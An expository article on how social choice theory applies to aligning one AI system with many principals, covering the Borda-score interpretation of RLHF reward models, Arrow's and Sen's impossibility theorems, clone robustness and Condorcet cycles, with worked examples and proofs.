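# Impossibility theorems for aggregating the preferences of several principals in AI alignment

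## What does it mean to align one AI system with several principals?

AI alignment means getting artificial intelligence systems to act in line with what people intend, prefer and consider acceptable. The simplest version of the problem involves one person, but in practice a single chatbot answers millions of people who disagree about what a good answer is, and the company that trains it has its own views. Unless someone decides whose preferences count and how to combine them, the training procedure determines both by default.

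Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision. It developed from the study of elections and committees, and its most famous results are proofs that no procedure has every property one would want. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys a growing body of work that applies this theory to language models, the programs behind chatbots.

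*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' judgments of which answers help them. Most of the customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less often. The majority gains a little convenience, while poorer students lose information they need to work out whether they can afford college. This tradeoff results from how the training combines the customers' judgments, without anyone at the company having chosen it.

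### Principals, profiles and rules

A principal is a person or group whose preferences the AI system is supposed to serve. The obvious candidates are users, developers, and businesses that build products on a model. Groups of citizens can also be principals if a developer consults them. Annotators, who are paid to compare a model's answers, are a less clear case because their preferences go into the training data mostly as a stand-in for those of a wider public.

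*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principal" more narrowly. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, namely Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and users. Claude should also consider the interests of third parties, but they are not principals. Any theory of aggregation must first decide who counts as a principal, because no rule for combining preferences can make up for preferences that nobody recorded.

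Halpern and colleagues point out that disagreement remains even when a model follows a written document of this kind instead of people, because people with different values had to settle on the principles and someone still has to use discretion when two principles conflict. Another approach is to rank the sources of instructions. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has an authority level and the higher level prevails in a conflict, with some hard rules that neither developers nor users can override. This also combines what several parties want, by precedence instead of by counting.

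A preference profile lists every principal's preferences over the same options. An aggregation rule takes a profile and returns a collective result. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, separates social welfare functions, which return a full ranking of the options, from social choice functions, which return one winner. A rule can also return a probability distribution, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for another. This is natural for a language model, which already gives different answers to the same prompt on different occasions, though it would be odd in an election. A trained model's policy is its probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

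*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes other differences between voting and model training. An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In training, each annotator sees only a few pairs of answers from an unlimited supply, and different annotators see different pairs. Training also has to produce a function that can score answers nobody has judged, rather than a single winner. A theorem about elections therefore has to be adapted before it applies to a chatbot, and the adaptation can fail.

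In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject "multi-principal alignment as preference aggregation", one of four theses that they say the field too often takes for granted. They argue that the aggregate of people's stated preferences may not reflect their welfare or what is acceptable, and they would rather have the affected parties negotiate norms for each role an AI system plays. This is a serious objection to treating annotators' choices as a definitive account of anyone's values. It is a weaker objection to aggregation itself, because the negotiating parties would also disagree about norms, and some procedure would have to turn their positions into one agreed text. Meanwhile, the standard training method does aggregate preferences, in a way that can be described exactly.

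### From comparisons to a policy

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a base model that can already write fluent answers. For a given prompt, the model generates two answers and an annotator picks the better one. Repeating this many times, with many annotators, yields a large set of comparisons.

The developers then fit a reward model, a function $r$ that gives each answer one number. To get from comparisons to numbers they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $y \succ y'$ for "the annotator prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$". The assumption is that

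$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance.

Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. That is the same as minimising the logistic loss, a sum over all comparisons in which $y^+$ is the answer the annotator picked and $y^-$ the one they passed over:

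$$\sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\Big).$$

A comparison adds almost nothing to the sum when the picked answer has a much higher reward than the other, and a lot when it has a lower reward.

In the last step the developers adjust the policy $\pi$ so that its answers earn high rewards, with a penalty for straying from the base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the optimisation works perfectly, the result has a simple form:

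$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and the number $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward changes the probabilities.

This makes sense if there is one true quality scale and annotators read it with some error. But suppose five of nine annotators firmly prefer answer A and the other four firmly prefer B. The comparisons look the same as they would if all nine wavered and each chose A five times in nine. The reward model therefore treats a real disagreement as noise. It still gives each answer a single score, and that score must reflect some way of weighing the five against the four.

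### The fitted reward ranks answers by Borda score

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting method in the eighteenth century that now carries his name. Each voter ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every rival that the voter places below it. An equivalent definition suits language models better. The Borda score of an answer is the chance that a randomly drawn principal prefers it to a randomly drawn rival:

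$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution from which the developers draw answers for comparison, and a comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie, worth one half.

Now idealise the fitting step. Suppose the developers have unlimited comparisons, so that they know $P(y \succ z)$ for every pair, and suppose each answer has its own free score, tied to no other answer's. Under these conditions the fitted reward ranks the answers exactly by Borda score. The proof, as Halpern and colleagues give it, is short. With unlimited data the loss becomes

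$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

Its derivative with respect to the score of one answer $y$ is

$$D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big].$$

At the minimum $r^*$ this derivative is zero for every answer, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r^*(y) - r^*(z))\big] = \text{Borda}(y).$$

In words, the fit gives each answer the right average chance of winning. The left-hand side depends on $y$ only through the number $r^*(y)$, and it rises strictly as that number rises. So a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward, and the other way round. ∎

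This argument requires the loss to have a minimum. If everybody prefers one answer to all the others, there is no minimum, because the loss keeps falling as that answer's reward goes to infinity. Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with this by adding a small penalty on large rewards, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$. When all pairs are equally likely, the penalty only adds a multiple of $r^*(y)$ to the left-hand side. The left-hand side still increases with $r^*(y)$, so the proof still holds.

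Ernst Zermelo found the key equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again in 1952. They and several later authors assumed that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The proof above doesn't make this assumption, so it applies to people who disagree. The Stanford chapter gives a related result for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and warns that the link to Borda fails when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. That warning seems too strong for the idealised fit. The chapter's other warning, about how developers pick the pairs to compare, is justified because the distribution $D$ is part of the definition of the score.

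A reward model is an aggregation rule, even if nobody meant to build one. Real reward models only approximate the rule because they have finite data and shared parameters.

### Nine principals and three answers

Suppose nine principals rank three possible answers, A, B and C. Five rank A over B over C, and the other four rank B over C over A.

Suppose five principals rank A first, B second and C third, while four rank B first, C second and A third. A wins under majority rule because it beats both B and C by 5 to 4 in direct comparisons. B wins under the Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, because it gets 13 points to A's 10 and C's 4.

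The theorem implies that an idealised reward model gives the same ranking as the Borda count. If the developers compare all three pairs equally often and set A's reward at 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.50 for B and about −1.02 for C. The model's predictions compare with the principals' preferences as follows:

| Comparison | Principals who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
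| A over B | 56% | 38% |
| A over C | 56% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Every line is wrong, and the first has the wrong winner, but each answer's average win rate is exactly right. For example, A wins 56% of its comparisons in both columns. The fit cannot match all three pairs because it has only three numbers to set, and only the differences between them matter.

The policy step then enlarges the difference. If the base model gives each of the three answers with equal probability, optimizing with strength $\beta = 1$ produces a model that gives B 55% of the time and A 33%. At $\beta = 5$, the model gives B 93% of the time and A 7%, although five of the nine principals prefer A to B.

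Whether this is a mistake depends on what we want from the rule. B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of four people, so a system that has to serve all nine might well do better with B. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability, and they report the classic complaint that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. But B's lead, awkwardly, comes entirely from the presence of C, an answer that nobody prefers to B. Without C, Borda agrees with the majority. Even with C, the result depends on how often the developers sample it. If C makes up less than one ninth of the sampled answers, the fitted reward puts A first, so an engineering choice about sampling can settle a dispute among the principals.

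A choice about data cleaning would also change the winner, even with the same principals and loss function. Many developers reduce the labels for each pair to the majority's choice before fitting, and discard the split as noise. Every preference probability is then 0 or 1, and an answer's average chance of winning becomes the share of majority contests it wins. Halpern and colleagues identify this as another known voting method, the Copeland rule. A wins both of its contests, so it comes first.

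### What an impossibility theorem claims

Because the choice of rule matters this much, we might list the conditions a good rule should meet and then look for a rule that meets them all. An impossibility theorem proves that no rule in a given class meets every condition on such a list. The best-known example is Kenneth Arrow's, which is about rules that rank three or more options.

A very small case has all the parts. Two principals must settle on A or B, and the class consists of the rules that take their two preferences and return either one answer or a declaration of a tie. Consider three conditions:

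- If the principals trade preferences, the result stays the same.
- If A and B trade places in everyone's preferences, they trade places in the result.
- The rule never declares a tie.

Suppose the first principal prefers A and the second prefers B. If they trade preferences, the first condition requires the result to stay the same. But swapping A and B in the original profile produces the same new profile, so the second condition requires the result to switch. Only a tie meets both requirements, and the third condition forbids ties, so no rule in the class meets all three conditions.

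Any two of the conditions can hold together, though. Always following the first principal satisfies the last two. Choosing A whenever the principals disagree satisfies the first and third. Declaring a tie whenever they disagree satisfies the first two. "Trilemma" is therefore a stronger term than "impossibility", because it means that giving up any one condition allows the other two to hold. Showing this takes an example for each pair, since a proof that all three conflict leaves open the possibility that two of them are already incompatible on their own.

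The class of rules a theorem covers matters as much as the conditions it imposes. If a rule may return a probability distribution over answers, it can toss a fair coin whenever the two principals disagree. This treats both principals alike, treats both answers alike, and always ends with one answer. The coin toss doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance. An impossibility theorem therefore rules out fair alignment for a particular system only if that system uses a rule the proof covers.

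Dai and Fleisig warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input cannot work, because whether its conditions are worth meeting depends on the decision. A condition that is essential for electing a president may matter little for choosing between two summaries of a news article.

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) proves a recent theorem of this type about a model retrained repeatedly on outputs that two disagreeing parties select. The long-run result cannot simultaneously be independent of the starting model, preserve both parties' favourite outputs, and give the two parties equal influence. The proof covers selection by the Bradley–Terry formula with preferences that never change.

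## Why can no rule satisfy Arrow's conditions, and does this apply to AI training?

The small impossibility with two principals and two answers depends on an even split. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, proves Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, with two options and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that always picks one winner, treats the voters alike, treats the options alike, and never drops a winner because a voter ranked it higher. Arrow's theorem concerns the problems that arise with a third option.

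### The five conditions

Arrow studied rules that turn a preference profile into one ranking. Each principal ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties. The rule sees only these rankings, so it has no information about how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every possible profile.
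- Social ordering: the result ranks all the options, perhaps with ties, and is transitive. If it puts X above Y and Y above Z, it puts X above Z.
- Unanimity: if every principal prefers X to Y, the result puts X above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if every principal compares X and Y the same way in two profiles, the two results also compare X and Y the same way.
- No dictator: there is no principal whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever the others prefer.

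Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options and a finite number of principals, any rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator, so no rule meets all five.

The mathematics of Arrow's theorem is not in dispute. *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (Yamamoto, 2023) recounts that Arrow adjusted his conditions after an early reader found minor mistakes in his original argument, and that computer scientists later used the theorem to test their proof-checking programs. Yamamoto's own derivation, in pure formal logic, takes 2,313 lines for two people and three options, though the usual argument in words is much shorter.

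### The proof: shrinking a decisive group

A group of principals is decisive for X over Y if the result ranks X above Y whenever everyone in the group does, whatever the others prefer. By unanimity, the group of all principals is decisive for every pair of options. The proof starts with this group and removes people until one remains. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls the proof's two steps field expansion and group contraction.

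Field expansion means that power over one pair spreads to every pair. Suppose a group G gets its way on X over Y in the hardest case, when everyone in G prefers X to Y and everyone else prefers Y to X. Take a third option Z, and any profile in which everyone in G prefers X to Z. Now move only Y. Place it between X and Z for the members of G, and above both X and Z for everyone else. In this new profile:

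- The result puts X above Y, because this is the hardest case, in which G gets its way.
- It puts Y above Z, because everyone prefers Y to Z.
- It therefore puts X above Z, by transitivity.

Moving Y changed nobody's preference between X and Z. By IIA, the result must also put X above Z in the profile we started with, so G is decisive for X over Z. If we instead place X between Z and Y for the members of G, and below both for everyone else, a mirror-image argument shows that G is decisive for Z over Y. By repeating these two moves, we can get from any pair of options to any other, so G is decisive for every pair.

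Group contraction means that a decisive group with two or more members always contains a smaller decisive group. Split G into two parts, G₁ and G₂, with at least one person in each, and consider this profile:

| Principals | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | X | Y | Z |
| G₂ | Z | X | Y |
| Everyone else | Y | Z | X |

All of G prefers X to Y, so the result ranks X above Y. If the result ranks Z below X, it follows G₁'s preference for X over Z against everyone else's. By IIA, this happens in every profile with the same split over X and Z, so field expansion makes G₁ decisive for every pair. If the result ranks Z level with X or higher, then Z is above Y. Only G₂ prefers Z to Y, so by the same reasoning G₂ is decisive for every pair.

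Either way a smaller group is decisive. Since the number of principals is finite, repeating the split eventually leaves a single person, who is a dictator. ∎

Each step of the proof builds one convenient profile and then extends the result to many others, which only IIA permits. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) reuses field expansion for rules that take only a sample of the population as input.

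### Sen's theorem on rights and unanimity

Amartya Sen published a second impossibility in 1970 that needs neither IIA nor a transitive ranking. The rule only has to name at least one acceptable option for every profile. Sen adds two requirements:

- Unanimity: if every principal prefers X to Y, then Y is not acceptable.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two principals each have a private pair of options. If such a principal prefers one option of the pair, the other is not acceptable.

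No rule meets both requirements for every profile.

Suppose an assistant serves two siblings, Ana and Ben, and can work out their odds of inheriting a family illness. Suppose also that it can tell only Ana the odds, only Ben, or neither. Ana would rather neither of them knew, but if one of them has to know, she would rather it were her, to spare Ben. Ben thinks the odds should be known. He would most like Ana to be told, would next prefer to be told himself, and least wants neither of them to be told.

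| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Tell neither | Tell Ana | Tell Ben |
| Ben | Tell Ana | Tell Ben | Tell neither |

Ana decides between "tell Ana" and "tell neither", because the assistant tells Ben nothing in either case. She prefers not to know, which rules out "tell Ana". By the same principle, Ben decides between "tell Ben" and "tell neither", and he prefers "tell Ben", which rules out "tell neither". But both siblings prefer "tell Ana" to "tell Ben", so unanimity rules out "tell Ben" and no acceptable option is left.

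This proves the theorem for private pairs that share one option. If both people have the same private pair, they only need to disagree about it. If the pairs have nothing in common, say X and Y for one person and Z and W for the other, let the first person rank W over X over Y over Z and the second rank Y over Z over W over X. Their rights rule out Y and W, and unanimity rules out X and Z. Any further options can go at the bottom of everyone's ranking, where unanimity removes them, and any further principals need only share the unanimous preferences. ∎

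The problem arises when people have preferences about what the assistant says to someone else. An assistant that gave each sibling the conversation they wanted would tell Ben the facts and not tell Ana, although both would prefer the reverse. That seems tolerable to me, since Ben's wish that Ana face the facts is a poor reason to override her choice. Sen held a similar view of the general case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argued that even the limited demands of unanimity may be morally excessive.

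### Does universal alignment follow the same fate?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to RLHF. The voters are the annotators, and the options are stretches of conversation with the model. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating every annotator equally. Sen's theorem leads Mishra to conclude that a democratic procedure can let at most one annotator build private ethical preferences into the model regardless of what the others want. On this view, universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, and any model trained this way will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rule, for example in the document describing a model's training and testing, and that they build models for narrower groups of users.

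Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out treating annotators equally. His conditions require only that there be no dictator, which is much weaker, and many rules, including the Borda count, do treat annotators equally. The difficulty is that these rules can disagree with one another. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods produce three different winners. This is a good reason to disclose which rule was used, and it doesn't depend on an impossibility theorem.

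The conclusion from Sen's theorem goes further than the proof does. The theorem guarantees that, for any rule, rights and unanimity conflict in at least one possible profile of preferences. Whether a model's actual users have such a profile is an empirical question, and the proof doesn't imply that every user loses something. Mishra's example, in which two annotators rank three statements about a political party, doesn't produce a conflict. One ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1, so the only unanimous preference is for 3 over 1. Choosing statement 2 respects that preference and both rights that Mishra assigns.

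A simpler reason to doubt that one model can suit everybody is that a model that gives everyone the same answer can't satisfy two people who want different answers. Narrower models help with that, but they don't remove Sen's conflict. Ana and Ben still face it even though their assistant already treats them separately.

### RLHF gives up independence

Arrow's theorem is more useful for diagnosing which condition a method violates. The idealised reward model ranks answers by Borda score. Its rewards are numbers, so they always give a complete and transitive ranking. A small penalty on large rewards ensures that the fit exists for every preference profile. No annotator is a dictator, because all annotators' comparisons count equally.

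The Borda count also respects unanimity. If everyone prefers X to Y, then each person ranks X above Y and above everything they rank below Y, so X has the higher Borda score. The rule meets four of Arrow's five conditions, so by the theorem it must violate IIA.

The nine-principal example, where B leads A by 13 points to 10, shows the violation. Suppose the four principals who rank B over C over A switch to ranking B over A over C. They still prefer B to A, and the other five still prefer A to B. But A now leads B by 14 points to 13, so the ranking of A and B has flipped because four principals changed their minds about C.

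Deleting C has a similar effect. A then beats B by five to four, and A's fitted reward is about 0.22 higher than B's. If the base model gives A and B equally often, then after the policy step at strength $\beta = 5$ the model gives A 75% of the time, although it strongly favoured B when C was among the answers.

Deletion is strictly a different test from Arrow's condition, which compares two profiles over the same options, whereas deletion keeps the preferences and removes options. Arrow seems to have conflated the two when he motivated IIA with the example of a candidate who dies after the vote, since nobody's preferences need change in that example. Deletion is the more pressing problem for AI developers because they choose which answers are compared.

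### Is independence worth keeping?

Violating IIA is not obviously a fault. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of the 2000 US presidential election, IIA requires the ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, even though Nader was on the ballot and hardly irrelevant. In the nine-principal example, four principals put C between B and A, which is some evidence that they strongly dislike A. The Borda count uses this evidence, but the evidence exists only because C was on the list, and another list would have suggested something else.

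Relaxing Arrow's other conditions can also avoid the impossibility, but this has its own drawbacks. For example, majority rule works if principals disagree only about how long an answer should be, and each likes answers less the further they are from a favourite length. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have such "single-peaked" preferences, pairwise majority votes always produce a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. But few disputes about what a chatbot should say have only one dimension.

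Relaxing transitivity has limited benefit. Allan Gibbard showed that if only strict preferences have to be transitive, any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives power to an oligarchy, a group in which each member has a veto.

Collecting richer information than rankings is a more promising way to avoid the impossibility. Annotators could grade each answer, and the rule could rank answers by their median grade. With an odd number of principals, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good" or "poor". If their standards may differ widely, a similar impossibility result applies. Similarly, Sen proved that numerical measures of preference strength don't avoid the impossibility unless one can also compare strengths between people.

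Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson that a method based on rankings must weaken IIA to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. RLHF therefore violates a condition that other reasonable methods also violate. It is still unclear how much harm its particular violation does.

### Near-duplicate answers

In language models, the main harm comes from rewordings. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas, so the same answer can appear in many versions. The number of versions of each idea that annotators see depends on how the developers sample and filter answers, and has little to do with anyone's preferences.

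Voting theorists call such options clones. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate them with a dinner vote in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Listing the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options splits its supporters 26% to 26%, so the Indian restaurant wins with 48% when only first choices count. Clones can also change the winner under the Borda count, though in a different way.

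Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, construct a population of three types, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the annotators, who judge three answers. Call the answers D, E and F. Each type's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but the types have different rewards. Adding an exact copy of F changes the average win rates as follows:

| Answer | Three answers | With a copy of F |
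|---|---|---|
| D | 53% | 51% |
| E | 50% | 53% |
| F | 47% | 48% |

E beats F in 64% of comparisons, while D beats F in only 45%. Adding a copy of F therefore favors E, which replaces D as the option with the highest reward, even though the copy adds no new information and nobody's opinion has changed.

Adding copies of an answer can even make that answer lose. If the nine-principal example also includes seven rewordings of B, and every principal is indifferent between them and B, then A beats each rewording by five to four, while B only ties with each. With all ten answers in the comparisons, A's average win rate is 55.0% and B's is 54.4%, so the fitted reward ranks A first.

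The remedy begins with a definition. Procaccia and colleagues call a procedure robust to approximate clones if small additions have small effects. For every set of answers and every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there must be a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, whenever the developers add a new answer $y'$ within $\varepsilon$ of an existing answer $y$:

- the new rewards of $y$ and $y'$ differ by at most $\delta$, and
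- no existing answer's reward changes by more than $\delta$.

The definition assumes that the data reproduce the population's true preference probabilities. The example with D, E and F shows that the standard fit does not meet the definition, because even adding an exact copy, at distance zero, changes the rewards.

Procaccia and colleagues then repair the fit by giving crowded answers less weight. Let $S$ be the space of all possible answers, and let $w(y)$ be the share of $S$ that lies closer to $y$ than to any other answer in the comparisons. The new loss is

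$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

If the answers are spread evenly over the space, this loss equals the standard loss up to a constant factor. If an answer gains a near-copy, the two split the region that the original had to itself. An exact copy of F takes half of F's weight, and D still ranks first.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with a unit square, where three answers at corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near copy of the third answer is added at a distance of 0.1 from it, the pair has a combined weight of about 0.42, and the other two answers fall to 0.34 and 0.24. These small changes vanish as the copy moves closer to the third answer.

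They also tried the method on answers to the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but descriptions about art had the highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted fit, the averages barely changed. This is a constructed case with simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't establish how often clones cause problems in practice. Their theory also needs many comparisons of each pair, whereas a freshly generated answer usually appears in only one.

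The guarantee depends on how developers measure distance between texts. They need an embedding (a function that turns each text into a list of numbers), a way to measure distance between the lists, and a boundary for the space $S$. Halpern and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from detecting duplicates to specifying when two answers count as close. The proof assumes that people's rewards change only gradually with distance. An embedding that placed "take the tablets" beside "do not take the tablets" would break that assumption, and the method would treat opposite advice as a repetition.

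The weighting also doesn't restore IIA. The weighted fit still ranks answers by an average win rate, so including C can still change whether A or B ranks higher. C's effect now depends on how much of the answer space lies nearest to it, instead of how often the developers sample it. This is harder to distort by accident, but it is still a strange basis for choosing between A and B.

### How well does the theory of elections fit?

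All of this treats annotators as voters and answers as candidates. Arrow's theorem for the most part still applies to reward models, despite the differences Dai and Fleisig describe between elections and training, such as the unlimited supply of answers and the few pairs that each annotator sees.

Arrow's theorem still applies when a reward model learns from partial data. Arrow's rules take everyone's full ranking as input, while a reward model at best learns what share of people prefer one answer to another. But anyone who knew the full rankings could calculate those shares. A training procedure that met Arrow's conditions using only the shares would therefore give us a rule for full rankings that also met them, and the theorem shows that no such rule exists.

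An unlimited supply of answers doesn't avoid the impossibility, because the proof needs only three answers that people might rank in any order. Similarity between answers could matter more, since it limits which combinations of rankings can occur. Dai and Fleisig model each answer as a list of features, such as length or politeness, and each person's reward as a weighted sum of those features. With a single feature, people can only want more of it, want less of it, or not care, so majority rule works. With two or more features, any three answers that don't lie on a straight line can be ranked in any order, depending on a person's weights, so the impossibility applies to those three.

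The differences have more effect on which conditions are worth imposing. A ban on ties, or a guarantee that the majority's first choice wins, matters little when the aim is to score every answer, including ones nobody has seen. Dai and Fleisig therefore rewrite unanimity for reward models. If everyone's reward for one answer exceeds their reward for another by more than some margin $\varepsilon$, the model must also score the first answer more than $\varepsilon$ above the second, even for answers and people absent from the training data. This is stricter than Arrow's condition because it covers generalisation as well as aggregation.

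It is also unclear what the options are. Dai and Fleisig use pairs of a prompt and an answer, because a reward model has to score all such pairs on one scale. Conitzer and colleagues consider several other possibilities, including probability distributions over answers. If the options are distributions, a mixture of answers A and B is itself an option, and people's ranking of A and B may not reveal how they rank the mixture.

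In AI training, the voters need not be people or have equal weight. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers might reasonably give more weight to experienced annotators, which an election would forbid. They also suggest treating ethical principles as the voters, each with its own ranking of the possible answers. A dictator is then a principle that prevails whenever it ranks one answer above another. Arrow's conditions rule this out, but developers may want a rule against helping to build weapons to prevail in this way.

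## What happens when the majority preference runs in a circle?

The nine principals who disagreed about A, B and C still had a clear majority ranking, with A first, B second and C third. Some groups have no such ranking, and three principals are enough to show it:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 | A | B | C |
| Principal 2 | B | C | A |
| Principal 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three principals prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about majority voting in 1785. Each principal in the table has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when we count the majorities.

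### No single score fits a cycle

To match these majorities, a reward model would need $r(A) > r(B)$, $r(B) > r(C)$ and $r(C) > r(A)$. The first two inequalities imply $r(A) > r(C)$, which contradicts the third, so more data or a larger model wouldn't help.

The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, because each wins half its comparisons on average. It therefore predicts 50% for each pair, where the true figure is 67%. The policy step then leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. This happens only with perfectly balanced data, though. In a finite sample, one answer will come out slightly ahead by luck, and strong optimisation can make the policy choose that answer almost every time.

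Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, define a reward model as capturing a population's preferences if $r(y) > r(y')$ whenever a majority prefers $y$ to $y'$. This is a weak requirement because it ignores the size of the majority. They prove that, if no pair of answers is tied, such a reward model exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

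The three inequalities above show why a cycle rules out a reward model, and longer cycles fail in the same way. For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle, and let each answer's reward be the number of majority contests it wins. If $y$ beats $y'$, then $y$ also beats everything that $y'$ beats, because otherwise some answer $z$ would complete a circle: $y$ beats $y'$, $y'$ beats $z$, and $z$ beats $y$. So $y$ wins at least one more contest than $y'$ and has the higher reward. ∎

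The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward model exists, but the standard fit may not find it. The nine principals' majority preferences contain no cycle, and rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C match all of them. The standard fit still puts B first, so it can fail even without a cycle.

### How likely is a cycle?

Cycles are uncommon with three answers. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and when Liu and colleagues simulated different ways of dividing a population among these rankings, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. If three principals each pick one of the six rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, which is also about 6%.

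The picture changes with many answers. Under an assumption called impartial culture, each principal independently draws a ranking, and all rankings of the $n$ answers are equally likely. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more principals

$$P(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. It's easy to see why with three principals. Divide the answers into separate groups of three. Each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that no group does is at most $(17/18)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}$. That is about 15% for 100 answers and 0.3% for 300.

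Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which principals tend to rank some answers above others. Each answer $y$ has a weight $\lambda_y$, and each principal builds a ranking from the top down, picking each answer from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The exponential bound still holds if all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits as the number of answers grows, though the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of principals.

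A cycle somewhere in a long list would matter less if one answer beat all the others. Such an answer is a Condorcet winner, and it makes an obvious choice even if the answers below it go round in circles. But under the same assumptions Condorcet winners also become rare. With $m$ principals, the probability that one exists shrinks roughly as

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. For three principals this is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 100 answers to 10,000 makes a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. The result holds even if one answer has a much larger weight than the rest, because with enough rivals, one of them will by chance sit above it in two of the three rankings. It also holds if just over half of the principals follow the Luce model and the others have any rankings at all.

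### Do real preferences look like this?

These results keep the number of principals fixed while the list of answers grows. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, instead fixes the list and lets the number of principals grow. An adversary chooses each principal's probability distribution over rankings from a permitted set, and the rankings are then drawn at random. Each permitted distribution must give every ranking at least some minimum positive probability. If no mixture of these distributions has a majority cycle, counting cycles that include ties, the probability of a cycle falls exponentially as the number of principals grows. Otherwise, the adversary can keep that probability above a fixed positive level, however many principals there are.

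Impartial culture falls on the bad side of this line because it makes every pair of answers a tie on average, while a Luce model with no two weights equal falls on the good side. Under that Luce model, cycles are therefore almost certain with three principals and an unlimited number of answers, but almost impossible with a fixed list of answers and millions of principals.

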